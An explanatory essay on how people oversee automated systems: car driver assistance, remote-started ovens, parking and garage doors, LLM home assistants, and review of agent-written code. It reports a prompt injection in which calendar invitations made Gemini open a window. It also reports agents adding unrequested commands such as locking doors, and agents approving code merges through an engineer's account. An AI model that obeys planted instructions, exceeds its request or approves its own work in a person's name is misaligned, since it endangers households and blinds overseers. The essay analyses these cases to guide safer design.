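On a dark road, there may have been no chance to avoid the crash. If the headlights first picked out the lorry at 80 metres, the same driver would have started braking only 9 metres before reaching it. Somebody with both hands on the wheel might have reacted sooner and swerved, but the last dependable chance to prevent the crash came earlier, when the car's speed was set. A driver who needs 2.14 seconds to react can stop within 80 metres only from about 80 km/h or less. A driver supervising a car at night therefore has to judge, before any obstacle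 is visible, whether the car is going too fast for anyone to prevent a crash.

A warning might not have helped either. The published timeline does not include the system's own warnings, but UNECE's Regulation 171, which does not apply in China, would have allowed a car to wait 15 seconds before adding a sound or vibration to a hands-off warning, and the crash came after 14 seconds.

Stopping the car automatically does not always prevent a crash. On 1 February 2026, also in Jiangxi, an inexperienced driver in a borrowed car took both hands off the wheel on another expressway. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the system detected no hands and slowed the car to a stop, and a lorry then hit it from behind. Nobody was hurt, and the police held the driver fully responsible.

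### The rescues that nobody reports

Crash records include only the dangerous errors that drivers failed to catch. If software makes *E* dangerous errors and drivers catch each with probability *d*, the expected number of crashes is *E* × (1 − *d*). The 14 crashes that NHTSA listed in October 2025 could come from 28 dangerous errors of which drivers caught half, or from 1,400 of which they caught 99%. If there were 28, the software is good but supervision is poor, and the remedy is to monitor drivers better. If there were 1,400, drivers are supervising very well, and even a small lapse in their attention would cause many more crashes.

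Owners' complaints include some of the missing cases. Of the 44 complaints in NHTSA's first count, only three involved a crash. In some of the others the driver presumably intervened, and in some the junction was empty. But people complain when they are frightened or annoyed, so a driver who brakes calmly and drives on probably won't file a complaint.

Counting every override as a rescue would overstate how often drivers prevent harm, because they also take over to choose a different lane or out of impatience. In a road experiment by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, eight professional driving assessors rode in a car that seemed to drive itself in traffic jams but was controlled by a hidden person. The assessors received 88 requests to take over, and took control another 43 times without being asked. They watched the traffic constantly and often acted before the system did. Nobody can say how many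 of the 43 interventions prevented harm, and the experimenters had deliberately let some situations get worse.

An override can even cause the harm. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major American transport accidents. A tally of crashes with the system "in use" can therefore lead readers to blame the software for a driver's action, or the driver for a desperate attempt to correct the software. The tally also depends on how far back investigators look. In the visibility case, NHTSA asks about every crash in which FSD was on in the 15 seconds before impact. With a cut-off of one second, a driver who grabbed the wheel two seconds before impact would appear to have been driving without FSD.

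The facts of a crash are sometimes uncertain. After a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 and seriously injured two police officers, its driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed whether it was on, according to Digital Trends. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal filings, but redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

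Better evidence would cover ordinary drives as well as crashes. It would include where the driver was looking before each override and a simulation of what the car would have done without it. Carmakers hold much of the necessary data. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the steering, braking and accelerator inputs from 30 seconds before the first violation in each reported crash. Those inputs should show how late drivers intervened when they failed to prevent the crash. The data on successful interventions remains in the cars' logs.

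## Switching on ovens, doors and parked cars from a distance

A cook who starts an oven from a train cannot look at the kitchen, whereas a driver supervising a car can look at the road, even if some fail to. Somebody may have left a plastic tray in the oven or a tea towel on the hob since breakfast, and the cook will not discover either by paying closer attention to the phone.

IEC 60335-1, the international safety standard for household appliances, has a note about careless habits that become dangerous when an appliance starts unexpectedly. People put away small appliances that are still plugged in, leave flammable things on heating surfaces, and put objects next to motorised appliances that they don't expect to start. They probably get into these habits because they do no harm while the appliance stays off.

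### The rules of 2006

The rules on remote commands date from a 2006 amendment by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), *Household and similar electrical appliances*. The amendment defined *remote operation* as control by a command that someone can give out of sight of the appliance, for instance through a telephone network or by sound.

The word "can" makes this definition broad. A cook who taps a phone while standing in front of the oven is still operating it remotely, because the same tap would work from the office. An infrared handset alone does not count, because its beam needs a clear line of sight to the appliance.

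For an oven, IEC's main requirements are these:

- The oven must have a switch that stops it, and people must be able to see and reach the switch easily (clause 22.40).
- The cook must set how long the oven will run before it can start (22.49).
- The controls on the oven take priority over remote commands (22.50).
- Somebody must set a control on the oven to remote operation before it will obey a remote command, and the oven must show that it is in this mode (22.51).

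Clause 22.51 covers the local enabling step. Clause 22.49 sets a time limit in case the cook loses contact with the oven. If the cook starts the oven at 17:00 for an hour and the internet connection fails at 17:05, the cook can no longer cancel, but the oven still switches off at 18:00. Washing machines and dishwashers don't need a preset time because they stop at the end of their cycle.

The stop switch and the priority rule help anyone at home. Someone who finds the oven heating a tray can stop it without looking for the person with the phone.

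IEC does not limit how long remote operation stays enabled or list anything that cancels it, so an oven that somebody enabled in January could still be switched on by phone in March. The oven's indicator would show that remote operation was enabled, but only a person in the kitchen could see it.

IEC waives the stop switch, the manual setting and the indicator for appliances that can run continuously, automatically or remotely without causing a hazard. Its examples are fans, storage water heaters, air conditioners, refrigerators and the motors that drive awnings, windows, doors, gates and shutters. A gate is a less obvious example than a fan because it can close on someone, and IEC has separate parts of the standard for such drives.

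### Checking who sent the command

The 2020 edition keeps all four requirements. India adopted that edition unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Household and Similar Electrical Appliances* (2024). IEC's *Amendment 1* (2025) revises other construction rules but not these four.

The definition of remote operation has changed to allow commands from any "entity", which can be a person, another device or a service. The oven therefore needs the same enabling step whether the remote command comes from the cook, a timer program, a voice assistant or an AI agent.

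Commands can also go wrong in more ways when there are more possible senders, and the new Annex U deals with some of these problems. Before an appliance accepts remote communication, it must use cryptography to verify the sender's identity and check that the sender has permission. It must also detect messages that arrive damaged, repeated or out of order, and handle several senders at once, such as two people who set different temperatures.

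A late message can be as dangerous as a forged one. If a cook taps "start" at 17:00 and a failing network delivers the command at 23:00, the oven may heat up while everyone is asleep. The annex suggests measures such as a time stamp, which lets the appliance detect an outdated command.

*IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U*, a guide from the American testing company UL, stresses that an appliance's safe operation must not depend on remote communication. So an overheating oven must protect itself even when it is offline, and its maker can't rely on the cook's phone to turn it off.

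Annex U applies only when remote communication could affect the software or data that keep a connected appliance safe. UL's examples are new software for a self-cleaning oven and a change to the settings of a washing cycle. The annex does not apply if all the safety measures work without software, for instance through a simple thermal cut-out. The standard gives a command to open or close a motorised door as an example of data that do not affect safety in this sense, so such a command does not by itself bring a gate under Annex U.

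These checks make it harder for a stranger to start the oven, but they give the owner no information about the tray. The owner can therefore still start a fire by sending an authenticated command that arrives on time.

The new rules are also reaching some appliances sooner than others. IEC allows the 2020 edition to be used only with product-specific parts written for it. One such part, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024), covers washing machines and adds its own requirements for remote operation to clause 22.51.

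A general rule may not be enough for some appliances, such as washing machines. A washing machine stops by itself, so a preset time adds nothing, but a cat can climb into the drum after someone has enabled the machine. The IEC requires the door interlock to survive 10,000 openings and closings, or 13,000 if the machine also dries. The interlock prevents people from reaching into a turning drum, but it cannot detect what is inside.

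### American ranges: the closed door and the standing permission

American rules for electric ranges, which combine a hob and an oven, cover the door in more detail. *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018), from Intertek, another testing company, sets out changes to the American standard, UL 858. Ranges already certified by Intertek had until 1 September 2020 to comply.

UL 858 distinguishes between cooking that people normally attend and cooking they normally leave alone. It forbids remote operation of the hob and remote grilling with the oven door open, but allows remote baking, steaming and grilling with the door closed. The distinction makes sense, because a pan of oil can catch fire within minutes and a hob has no walls to contain the flames.

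The ban also covers induction hobs, although they already check for some hazards. Under the same revisions, an induction hob may work only with a pan on it, and must not heat a small iron bar by more than 35 °C. If the cook removes the pan for more than 30 seconds, the hob must cut the power, and somebody has to reset it by hand before it heats again. These checks would probably keep a forgotten knife from getting too hot, but they can't detect whether the pan contains soup or oil.

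A remote control also must not disable a temperature limiter or interfere with a door lock in a way that creates a hazard. UL 858 lets the cook remotely cancel unattended cooking or change it while it is under way. It treats the two alike, although cancelling nearly always makes the kitchen safer and raising the oven from 150 °C to 250 °C might not.

The older version of the standard gave the cook two ways to use a phone with the oven:

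- **Program by phone, start at the oven.** The cook chose the settings remotely, but somebody had to press a start button on the oven within 10 minutes. Otherwise the oven cancelled the program.
- **Enable at the oven, start by phone.** The cook closed the door and set the oven to remote mode. If anyone opened the door before cooking began, the oven cancelled the remote operation. Closing the door again was not enough to restore it, and somebody had to operate a control as well.

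Intertek prints the old and new wording together, but the lettering of the clause suggests that the door rules must have been deleted. They were in items b and c, and the old items d, e and f are now b, c and d. The 10-minute start seems to have been deleted too, since the new item a lets the user enable remote operation once and then use it repeatedly "regardless of door openings or local use of the appliance".

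In place of the door rules, makers have to print a warning in the manual that the range can allow remote operation at any time, and that people should not store anything flammable or sensitive to heat in the oven, on it or near the hob. A maker can leave out the warning if the oven cancels remote operation when the door opens.

### Enabled at eight, started at five

Suppose a cook enables the oven at 08:00. At 13:00 a flatmate puts a plastic tray in it to clear the worktop. At 17:00, when nobody is at home, the cook taps "start" on a phone.

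| Rule | What happens at 13:00 | What happens at 17:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Old UL 858, start button at the oven | Nothing | The oven waits for someone to press the button, and cancels the program at 17:10 |
| Old UL 858, remote start with the door closed | Opening the door cancels the permission | The tap has no effect |
| Revised UL 858, permission stays in force | Nothing | The oven heats the tray |
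| General rules of IEC 60335-1 | Nothing, but the indicator is on | The oven heats the tray for the time the cook has set |

With the door rule, the flatmate protects the kitchen just by putting the tray in, because that withdraws the permission. They don't have to read a manual, notice an indicator or remember that the oven is connected. The new warning works only if the flatmate has read it or the cook has passed it on.

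The old rule did not cover a tray that was already in the oven. If the cook enabled remote operation at 08:00 without looking inside, the oven would heat the tray at 17:00. The rule also did not cover a tea towel on the hob, because somebody can put one there without touching the door.

It was also inconvenient, because a cook who enabled the oven, then opened it to add salt and forgot to enable it again, would come home to a cold dinner. If that happens often, people may press the button every time they pass without looking inside, which makes the check much less useful. Intertek does not report why UL 858 changed, but this inconvenience is a plausible reason.

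Still, the new rule changes what the cook confirms by pressing the button. It used to be roughly that the oven was ready for this meal, and now it is that the household wants an oven that works by phone, which a person may decide on the day of delivery. The oven remains human-in-the-loop because somebody still has to tap the phone, but that person need not have seen the oven recently.

The risk in any one household is small. Suppose a family starts the oven by phone twice a week, and once in 200 starts there is something in it that shouldn't be there. The family will heat such an object about once every two years. Most of these objects will be metal trays, which survive. But a million such households will heat about half a million of these objects a year, and there will be fires even if only a few are plastic or cardboard. These numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator may worry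 about a mistake that most owners will never notice.

UL 858 has a stricter rule for self-cleaning, when the oven burns off grease at a very high temperature. Before the cook can start the cycle by phone, somebody must select both self-cleaning and remote mode at the oven, and the door must lock as soon as they do. The flatmate then can't put the tray in, so the oven stays as the cook last saw it. Locking the door for a whole day would be impractical for ordinary baking.

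### When nobody meant to start the oven

An oven or hob can also start without anyone intending it. In 2019 The Verge, a technology news site, reported that at least three June countertop ovens had switched on during the night and heated to 400 °F (about 200 °C) or more. The manufacturer, June, blamed accidental taps in its app. It planned an update to let owners turn off remote preheating, and a later one to let the oven detect whether there was food inside.

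If June was right about the cause, requiring a fresh button press at the oven before each remote start would have made the taps harmless. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and the owners did not know why their ovens had come on. June's second idea would have the oven check its own contents, which a distant cook can't do. But recognising a chicken is easier than recognising everything people might leave in an oven.

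Ordinary knobs are involved in many more incidents. In August 2024 the American Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced that Samsung was recalling about 1.1 million electric ranges with knobs on the front. Since 2013 Samsung had received more than 300 reports of people or pets turning the knobs by accident. The ranges were involved in about 250 fires and about 40 injuries, and seven of the fires killed pets.

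LG recalled about 500,000 ranges in February 2025 for the same reason, after at least 86 reports and 28 fires. Samsung offered owners free locks or covers for the knobs, while LG sent a warning label and told owners to use the ranges' existing control lock. Unlike a cover, the control lock works only if the owner remembers to switch it on each time.

These recalls complicate the case for local controls. A person or a dog was at the range every time, so a command given at the appliance can still be unintentional. A remote connection can even help. The CPSC advised owners of Samsung's connected ranges to turn on phone notifications for when the hob is on.

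The low number of reported remote starts is weak evidence that they are safe. Few people start an oven by phone, while ranges with front knobs have been in millions of kitchens for years, and a fire investigator may not be able to tell whether a command came from an app.

Faulty electronics could also switch an appliance on. IEC 60335-1 tests for this by exposing appliances that are off or on standby to electrical disturbances. The appliances must stay off or, if they start, not malfunction dangerously.

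### Holding the button while the car moves

A parked car can hit someone within a second or two of starting to move, so requiring a person to enable remote parking hours earlier would be of little use. UNECE's Regulation No 79, which covers steering, instead requires a driver who parks a car from outside to keep holding a control for the car to move.

The driver starts the manoeuvre with a phone or key and must keep actuating the control until the car has parked. The car steers and controls its own speed, and the driver can't adjust either from the device. It must stop immediately if

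- the driver lets go;
- the device is more than 6 metres from the car, or less if the manufacturer sets a shorter limit;
- the car loses the signal;
- someone opens a door or the boot.

The car moves only while the driver presses the phone's screen, so it stops if the driver faints, drops the phone or the phone's battery runs out. The same control would make a phone-operated oven useless, because the user would have to keep pressing the screen for as long as an hour.

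The 6-metre limit matters as much as the button, because releasing the button helps only if the driver sees the danger in time. At 10 km/h, the top speed for this kind of parking, a car travels 2.8 metres while the driver takes one second to react, and another 1.3 metres while braking at 3 m/s². At a more typical 3 km/h, the total is just under a metre. A driver standing 6 metres away has a reasonable chance of noticing that a bumper is a metre from a post, but very little chance from 50 metres away with other cars in between.

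In the United States, where federal standards set no comparable distance limit, Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature lets owners bring the car to them across a car park. The owner holds a button in the app, and the car stops when they release it.

NHTSA opened an investigation into this feature in January 2025, covering about 2.6 million cars. It had received one complaint of a crash and knew of at least three more crashes from media reports. The cars apparently failed to detect posts or parked vehicles. NHTSA said the users had too little time to react, whether they relied on watching the car or on releasing the button.

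Four crashes among 2.6 million cars are not many, and none of those first reports involved a serious injury. NHTSA had no count of how often people used the feature, so the figures don't give a crash rate. But the reports show that an owner can have a working stop button, hold it correctly and still be unable to prevent a collision.

Holding a button is also weaker evidence of attention than it seems. A driver can rest a thumb on the screen while talking to somebody, just as they can rest a hand on a steering wheel. Some carmakers ask the driver to keep tracing a circle on the screen, which is harder to do absent-mindedly but may draw the driver's eyes from the car to the phone.

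### An alarm before the door closes

Closing a garage door remotely carries a similar danger but needs a different remedy. An owner at work can't see whether a child is standing underneath, and holding down a button wouldn't help without a view of the door.

American federal law therefore starts with requirements for the door itself. When a closing door hits an obstacle, it must reverse within two seconds. Stopping is usually safe enough for a car, but a door that only stopped could leave someone pinned beneath it. The door also needs a second safeguard, usually a light beam across the opening. A door without such a sensor may close only while someone holds the button, and it must reopen if they let go early.

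If someone can operate the door from out of sight, the opener must also sound an alarm and flash a light for at least five seconds before the door moves. During that time, anyone in the garage can press a control to keep the door from closing. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 6 metres in five seconds, about the length of a garage.

This resembles the veto at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, except that two people share the decision. The owner at work gives the command, and the person in the garage, who has information the owner lacks, has a chance to refuse it. The flatmate with the tray has no such chance, because they left the kitchen hours before the oven came on.

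A toddler or a cat will not understand the alarm, so the door also needs working sensors. If an obstacle makes the door reverse, the opener may try to close it once more. If that attempt also fails, the opener must block further unattended closing until someone uses an ordinary control, such as the button on the garage wall.

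## Home assistants: which commands run at once and which wait for approval

A person who closes a garage door from an app chooses both the device and the action. Telling a home assistant to "make it cosy in here" leaves both choices to the assistant, and the person may not know which devices it is about to use.

Older assistants could not act on a remark like "It's dark in this room" unless somebody had programmed a routine for it. Newer ones use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to work out what the person wants. According to Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, Alexa will respond to that remark by adjusting the lights in the room. An AI system that operates devices or other programs to carry out tasks, as well as answering in text, is called an *agent*.

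### From "make it cosy" to a dimmed lamp

Two research prototypes set the pattern for these agents. *Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that works through each request in a fixed sequence of steps. *SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) gives a language model tools, such as a device controller and a television guide, and lets it decide which to use next. In both designs, a vague request passes through roughly five stages, and the agent could consult a person at any of them.

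| Stage | What the agent does | What it could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Relates "cosy" to light, warmth and music | "Do you mean warmer or dimmer?" |
| Device lookup | Finds a lamp, a thermostat and a speaker | "Should I include the heating?" |
| Plan | Chooses 40% brightness, 21 °C and quiet jazz | "Shall I do all of this?" |
| Tool call | Sends a command to each device | "What is your code?" |
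| Change of state | The lamp dims and the music starts | "Is that better?" |

If the person ignores any of the first four questions, the room stays as it is. The agent asks the last question after it has already acted, which is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The home assistant Sasha first checks whether the home has any device that suits the request. If not, it says so and invites the person to explain. Otherwise it selects devices, makes a plan, carries it out and describes what it did, so that the person can object. With these steps, GPT-4 used a device when the home had nothing relevant in about 1% of commands, down from 16% without them. It wrongly turned down about 4% of commands, up from zero.

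SAGE can question the user at any stage, because asking is one of its tools, and it waits for the answer. When someone told it to "put on the game by the dresser", it found no record of which sport they followed, so it asked. It then looked up the channel, used a photo to work out which television stood by the dresser, and switched it on. But Rivkin and colleagues found that the tool could make SAGE over-cautious, questioning people instead of consulting its other sources. They changed its instructions to discourage this, and they regard the right balance as an open problem.

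*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes IoTGPT, an agent that divides a request into small tasks, fills in the settings from the person's past preferences and presents the whole plan for a single review. Reviewing a plan for a lamp is more trouble than correcting a mistake afterwards. For anything hard to undo, the planning stage is the best time to ask for approval, because the person can see which devices the agent will use and how. If the agent asks only at the interpretation stage, a person who answers "warmer" has not agreed to a specific setting such as 26 °C.

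### How often agents get it wrong

Rivkin and colleagues tested SAGE on 50 difficult tasks, and it completed 75% of them when using GPT-4. They had switched off its ability to ask questions so that the tests could run automatically. Six of the nine failures they analysed came from misunderstanding a vague request, and asking the user a question might have prevented these.

Two later benchmarks used larger sets of tasks. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, September 2025) tested 11 language models on 600 tasks in a simulated home. The best, GPT-4.1, completed 54%. To pass, a model had to make the required checks as well as reach the right result, so a lucky guess counted as a failure. Models often acted without checking the current state of the devices or the room. Some errors would have been obvious to anyone at home. For example, when a user asked GPT-4.1 to warm the kitchen with a heat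 pump, and the kitchen had none, it operated the one in the living room.

*SMH-Bench*, published in June 2026 by the appliance maker Midea and several universities, contains 1,100 tasks in seven categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 13 models tested, completed 85.2% of them when it could inspect the simulated home step by step. It did best on plain commands to a device (94%) and worst on setting up automations (64%). It completed 92% of ambiguous requests, but such scores depend on being able to inspect the home. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 91% of these requests when it could do so and only 61% when it had to answer at once from a summary.

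The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between 54% and 85% does not measure a year's progress. Stronger models have come out since June, and an assistant that uses one would probably do better. Still, at 94%, a household that gives 20 plain commands a day would see about one go wrong daily. Somebody can repeat a command that fails on a lamp, but the household may not notice until morning that a mistake has left the front door unlocked.

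Agents also do things that nobody requested. Yu and colleagues ran IoTGPT on 97 tasks with four language models, without the human review. On tasks it had not seen before, it added unrequested commands in 8% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. For example, when the instruction was to save energy if nobody was at home, it also added a command to lock the door. Yu and colleagues point out that some users would welcome this. However, it could lock out someone who has taken out the bins without a key.

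### Sorting commands by what a mistake would cost

A home assistant should wait for approval only on some commands, because asking every time would be tiresome and never asking would sometimes be dangerous. A sensible rule is to decide based on how easily someone can undo the action, how much harm it can do before then, whether anybody is there to notice, and how likely the assistant is to have identified the speaker correctly.

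| Command | Can someone undo it? | Harm from a mistake | If nobody is at home | If the wrong person asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | Yes, at once | Annoyance | Some wasted electricity | Hardly matters |
| Switch off the heating in winter | Yes, but not a burst pipe | None for hours, then possibly severe | Nobody feels the cold | Matters if the house will be empty |
| Unlock the front door | Yes, but not a burglary | Theft or worse | Nobody sees who comes in | Matters most |
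| Switch on the oven | Yes, if someone notices | Fire | Nobody sees what is inside | Matters if a child asks |

A home assistant should turn on a lamp at once. It can also adjust the thermostat at once within a range the household has chosen, say 16 to 23 °C, but it should ask before going outside that range. It should unlock the front door only after it has established who is asking. For the oven, requiring someone to enable remote operation at the appliance itself is a better safeguard than a "yes" from someone who is out.

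The rule applies to each command rather than to each device, because turning an oven off or locking a door is usually safe to do immediately, even when the opposite command needs approval. The type of device also doesn't always show the risk. King and colleagues note that naming a smart plug after the humidifier or guitar amplifier it powers gives the language model information about what the plug can be used for. If the same plug powered an electric heater, the owner's label would be the assistant's only sign that it should be careful.

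One request can also mix safe and risky commands. In a simulated home that had only smart lights, King's team asked GPT-4 to "let the guest in", and it turned on the entrance light. One rater found this plan reasonable, while another thought the assistant should have admitted that it could not open the door. In a home with a smart lock, the same request might unlock the door. The assistant could then turn on the light immediately but wait for approval before unlocking the door, so that the person's "yes" applies only to the door.

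Ordinary software between the agent and the devices should apply these rules, because a language model that misunderstands a request may misjudge its risk as a result. A fixed list of commands that need approval, such as "unlock", does not depend on the model's interpretation.

### How much people want the assistant to ask

King and colleagues invited seven people to spend 30 to 45 minutes each in a test home, giving whatever commands they liked. The participants gave 198 commands and corrected the agent's plan about 53 times (0.27 corrections per command). If the agent had asked for approval every time, roughly 145 of its requests would have been for plans that people accepted unchanged.

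That favours acting first and correcting later, but only for devices like those in the test home, which included lamps, curtains, a kettle and a television. The home had no door lock or oven, and its "cleaning robot" could only light up. People who correct a plan afterwards also don't necessarily wish the agent had asked first, since they may put up with a mistake such as the wrong music.

Participants also wanted different things from the same request. When one participant said they were leaving, the agent left the cleaning robot on, and the participant worried that it might malfunction in an empty house. Another was pleased that the robot would clean while they were at work. In a separate survey of 20 people, raters disagreed more than average on 40% of GPT-4's plans. The agent could ask each household once about the robot and remember the answer.

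IoTGPT stores people's corrections and uses them for similar requests. In a study with 15 participants, Yu and colleagues report that it reduced mental effort compared with existing approaches. But an approval given for one evening can affect what the agent does on later evenings, even though the person never agreed to a general rule.

### What the platforms require for doors and alarms

The large platforms already require extra steps for a few commands. In documentation last revised on 30 September 2026, Amazon tells developers that Alexa cannot unlock a door until someone enables unlocking in the Alexa app. The owner then needs a four-digit code, according to the lock maker eufy in *How to unlock the Smart Lock R20 with Alexa*. When the feature was new, Consumer Reports said that people had to speak the code every time and that three failed attempts would disable voice unlocking.

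Amazon requires owners to opt in before they can disarm a security system by voice, and Alexa then asks for a code each time. If the owner has created a new code for Alexa, Alexa checks it and passes on the command only if it is correct. Arming the system can involve a spoken confirmation instead. For example, if a window is open, the alarm company can refuse to arm the system and let Alexa ask whether to ignore that window.

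Meross' *How to use Alexa voice command to control the smart garage door* tells owners to set a code in the Alexa app before they use voice commands. *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*, a help page from a home-security company, lists unlocking, opening the garage and disarming as commands that need a four-digit code. All three make the house easier to enter, which explains why locking and arming have fewer restrictions.

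Anyone within earshot can learn a spoken four-digit code, so it does not prove who is speaking. Some companies do not allow unlocking by voice. SimpliSafe's *Can I use Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant* says that the company's lock will not open by voice, and that owners must use the app, a keypad or the lock itself.

The older Google Assistant requires a code before it operates locks, alarms and garage doors that the owner has protected with one, according to *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant*, by the smart-home company Homey. In an undated notice, the lock maker Nuki says that voice locking and unlocking stopped working with the switch to Gemini, the Assistant's successor, because of a limitation on security actions that need a code.

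Some owners worked around Gemini's refusal to control devices that require a PIN. In a discussion on Google's forum, *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, one person had gone back to Google Assistant on their phone and watch. Refusing a command is safe only if people don't then give it in a less careful way. Google's Home app also has a "One-tap unlock" setting for some locks, so a door that the assistant won't open may need only a tap on the phone.

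On the iPhone, Apple's Siri has long required the owner to unlock the phone before it will unlock a door. A fingerprint or face identifies the person better than a code spoken aloud, but the phone has to be within reach.

Home Assistant is open-source software that people run in their own homes. According to *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), its standard interface for language models covers only the devices an owner has made available and excludes all administrative tasks. If the owner leaves out the front door, the model cannot open it by mistake, but it also cannot lock it at bedtime. The researchers found this interface too restrictive for their agent, so they gave the agent broader access, which the owner could revoke at any time. They still kept critical devices out of their test home.

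### Instructions hidden in messages

An assistant that reads its owner's messages and calendar may treat text from a stranger as a request from the owner. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that text in invitations could make Gemini operate devices through Google Home, for example to open a window. Google responded with several defences, including having the assistant ask the user for confirmation more often before it acts.

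A request for approval helps if it names the action. Someone who has just asked about Tuesday's appointments and sees "Open the living-room window?" has a good reason to refuse, but if the request only said "Continue?", they wouldn't know what they were approving. Even a clear request is less useful if the assistant asks so often that people stop reading. Requiring a code adds separate protection because a stranger who writes an invitation won't know it, as long as the assistant can't use a stored copy.

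The sorting rule covers this case if the assistant treats any instruction it finds in a message as coming from an unknown speaker. Who gave the instruction matters far more for a ground-floor window than for a lamp.

### Approving a rule once

"Unlock the door when I get home" differs from "unlock the door" because the person approves it once and the system then repeats it indefinitely. Amazon says Alexa+ users can create routines entirely by voice, and the lock maker Schlage says an Alexa routine can include unlocking. If a routine runs without asking for the code, the owner's only approval is the one they gave when setting it up.

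Agents are worst at creating automations. In *SMH-Bench*, GPT-5.4 got about half of them wrong when it worked step by step. An automation passed only if it started under the right conditions and did the right thing.

A faulty rule can look reasonable to the person approving it. When King's team asked GPT-4 to "turn off the thermostat when I don't need it", it proposed turning the thermostat off once the living room reached a comfortable temperature. One person was very satisfied with this, but two others said they would want the thermostat off when they were out. The proposal also didn't mention turning the thermostat back on, so the house could get cold in winter after someone approved the rule.

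It also matters what the person has approved. For a request such as "turn the lights on when the TV goes off", SAGE writes a short program that checks the television every few seconds. When it goes off, the program runs the agent again with the instruction "turn the lights on", and the language model works out anew how to do it. The owner has therefore approved a sentence that could lead to different commands after somebody buys a new lamp or the company updates the model. IoTGPT installs specific commands that run when the condition is met. These adapt less well to changes in the home, but they stay as the owner approved them.

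A *preview* shows the owner what a rule will do before the assistant saves it. At a minimum, it should show what triggers the rule, which devices it controls and when it stops. A more useful preview would apply the rule to last month's sensor records and show, for example, that it would have unlocked the front door 58 times, including twice at three in the morning. Many people who would approve the rule from its description would object after seeing those two unlockings.

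IoTGPT tries out commands on simulated devices, in a *dry run*, before it sends anything to the real home. It returns any error messages to the language model for correction, typically for up to three to five rounds. The dry run catches a command that an air conditioner would reject, but only the person's review can catch a valid command that nobody wants, because a simulated lock opens on command just as a real one does.

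Scheduled actions need a dry run most, because a mistake may not show for hours. Seo and colleagues found that agents often recovered from errors when a device rejected a command immediately. But their scheduling tool acknowledged plans without checking that they could run, so the agents had no reason to revise an impossible one. Their simulator can speed up time, and an assistant could do the same to simulate a whole week before saving a rule.

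An *expiry date* ends a rule unless somebody renews it. This suits a rule that unlocks the door for a cleaner on Tuesdays, because if the owner forgets to renew it, the door stays locked. An expiry date is a bad choice for a rule that turns on the heating when the pipes are close to freezing. That rule should continue until somebody cancels it, with an occasional reminder that it exists.

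## Human review of machine-written code

A mistake in the software of a lock or an oven reaches every home that installs the update, whereas a badly written automation rule for a front door affects one household. Software companies therefore usually have someone other than the author read and approve a change before it is added to the product. AI agents now write a large share of these changes, far faster than people can read them, and engineers disagree about whether a person should still approve each one.

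### From an agent's draft to a release

A change typically goes through six steps:

1. A person describes the task, and an agent edits a separate copy of the code, called a *branch*. It saves its work in reversible steps called *commits*.
2. The agent opens a *pull request*, which proposes adding the change to the main version.
3. Software runs the tests and other automatic checks.
4. A reviewer reads the change, then approves it or asks for corrections.
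5. A person or a script *merges* the change into the main version.
6. The company *releases* the new version to its users.

The agent may also ask permission for single actions while it works, but the approval in step 4 determines whether the change is merged. The platform that hosts the code can require this approval. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this worked at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. GitHub, which hosted the company's code, blocked a change from being merged until the tests had passed and an account other than the author's had approved it. Any later edit cancelled the approval, so nobody could get one version approved and merge another. The same rule protected the branch from which the company released its product.

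GitHub checks which account gave an approval but doesn't verify who was using it. At Bashi AI, agents worked through people's accounts. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version, excluding routine bot updates, had a valid approval. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and an agent passed them on, but in other cases the agent decided, and nobody recorded which were which. Where the agent decided, the process was not human-in-the-loop, although GitHub shows an ordinary approval by a colleague.

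Manji also checked every merge since 28 September against GitHub's records. Of 332 merges, 24 lacked a valid approval or a passing test, because enforcement had lapsed or did not cover the branch. Manji recommends recording who made each decision separately from whose account submitted it, and denying agents access to the settings that control them. These findings come from the technical lead of one very small company, but any team whose agents use people's accounts could have the same problem.

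### One line in an oven timer

Suppose an oven's software ends any baking that someone started by phone after four hours, unless a person touches the oven. Owners complain that when they extend a slow roast from their phone, the oven sometimes adds less time than they asked for. The manufacturer passes the complaint to an agent, which changes one line (times are in minutes):

```
before:  end = min(end + extra, remote_start + 240)
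after:   end = end + extra
```

The old line adds the extra time but stops the oven no later than 240 minutes after the remote start. The new line adds the time without that limit, which fixes the complaint. The tests check that a 60-minute program stops after 60 minutes, that a 30-minute extension makes it stop after 90, and that cancelling works. They all pass because none of them tests a run longer than 240 minutes.

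The manufacturer's phone app has a "keep warm" feature that adds 30 minutes whenever a program is about to end. The old line would still have stopped the oven after four hours, but with the new one, a cook who turns on "keep warm" and goes away for the weekend leaves the oven on until Sunday. The oven still has a set running time, as IEC's clause 22.49 requires, but the app keeps extending it.

A reviewer who compares the two lines can see that the limit was deleted. To realise that the deletion matters, the reviewer also has to know that 240 is a safety limit and that the app extends programs by itself. The limit may appear only in a document about hazards, and the "keep warm" feature is in a different program, perhaps written by another team. Somebody who reads only the new line sees a correct addition, and the agent's description, "fix extension time", is true.

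A comment beside the old line reading "safety limit, see hazard 14" would have helped a lot. A test that starts the oven remotely, extends the program 20 times and checks that the oven is off after 241 minutes would have helped even more, because nobody would have to remember the limit once someone had thought to write the test.

### Four premises, tested

The argument for human review combines four premises:

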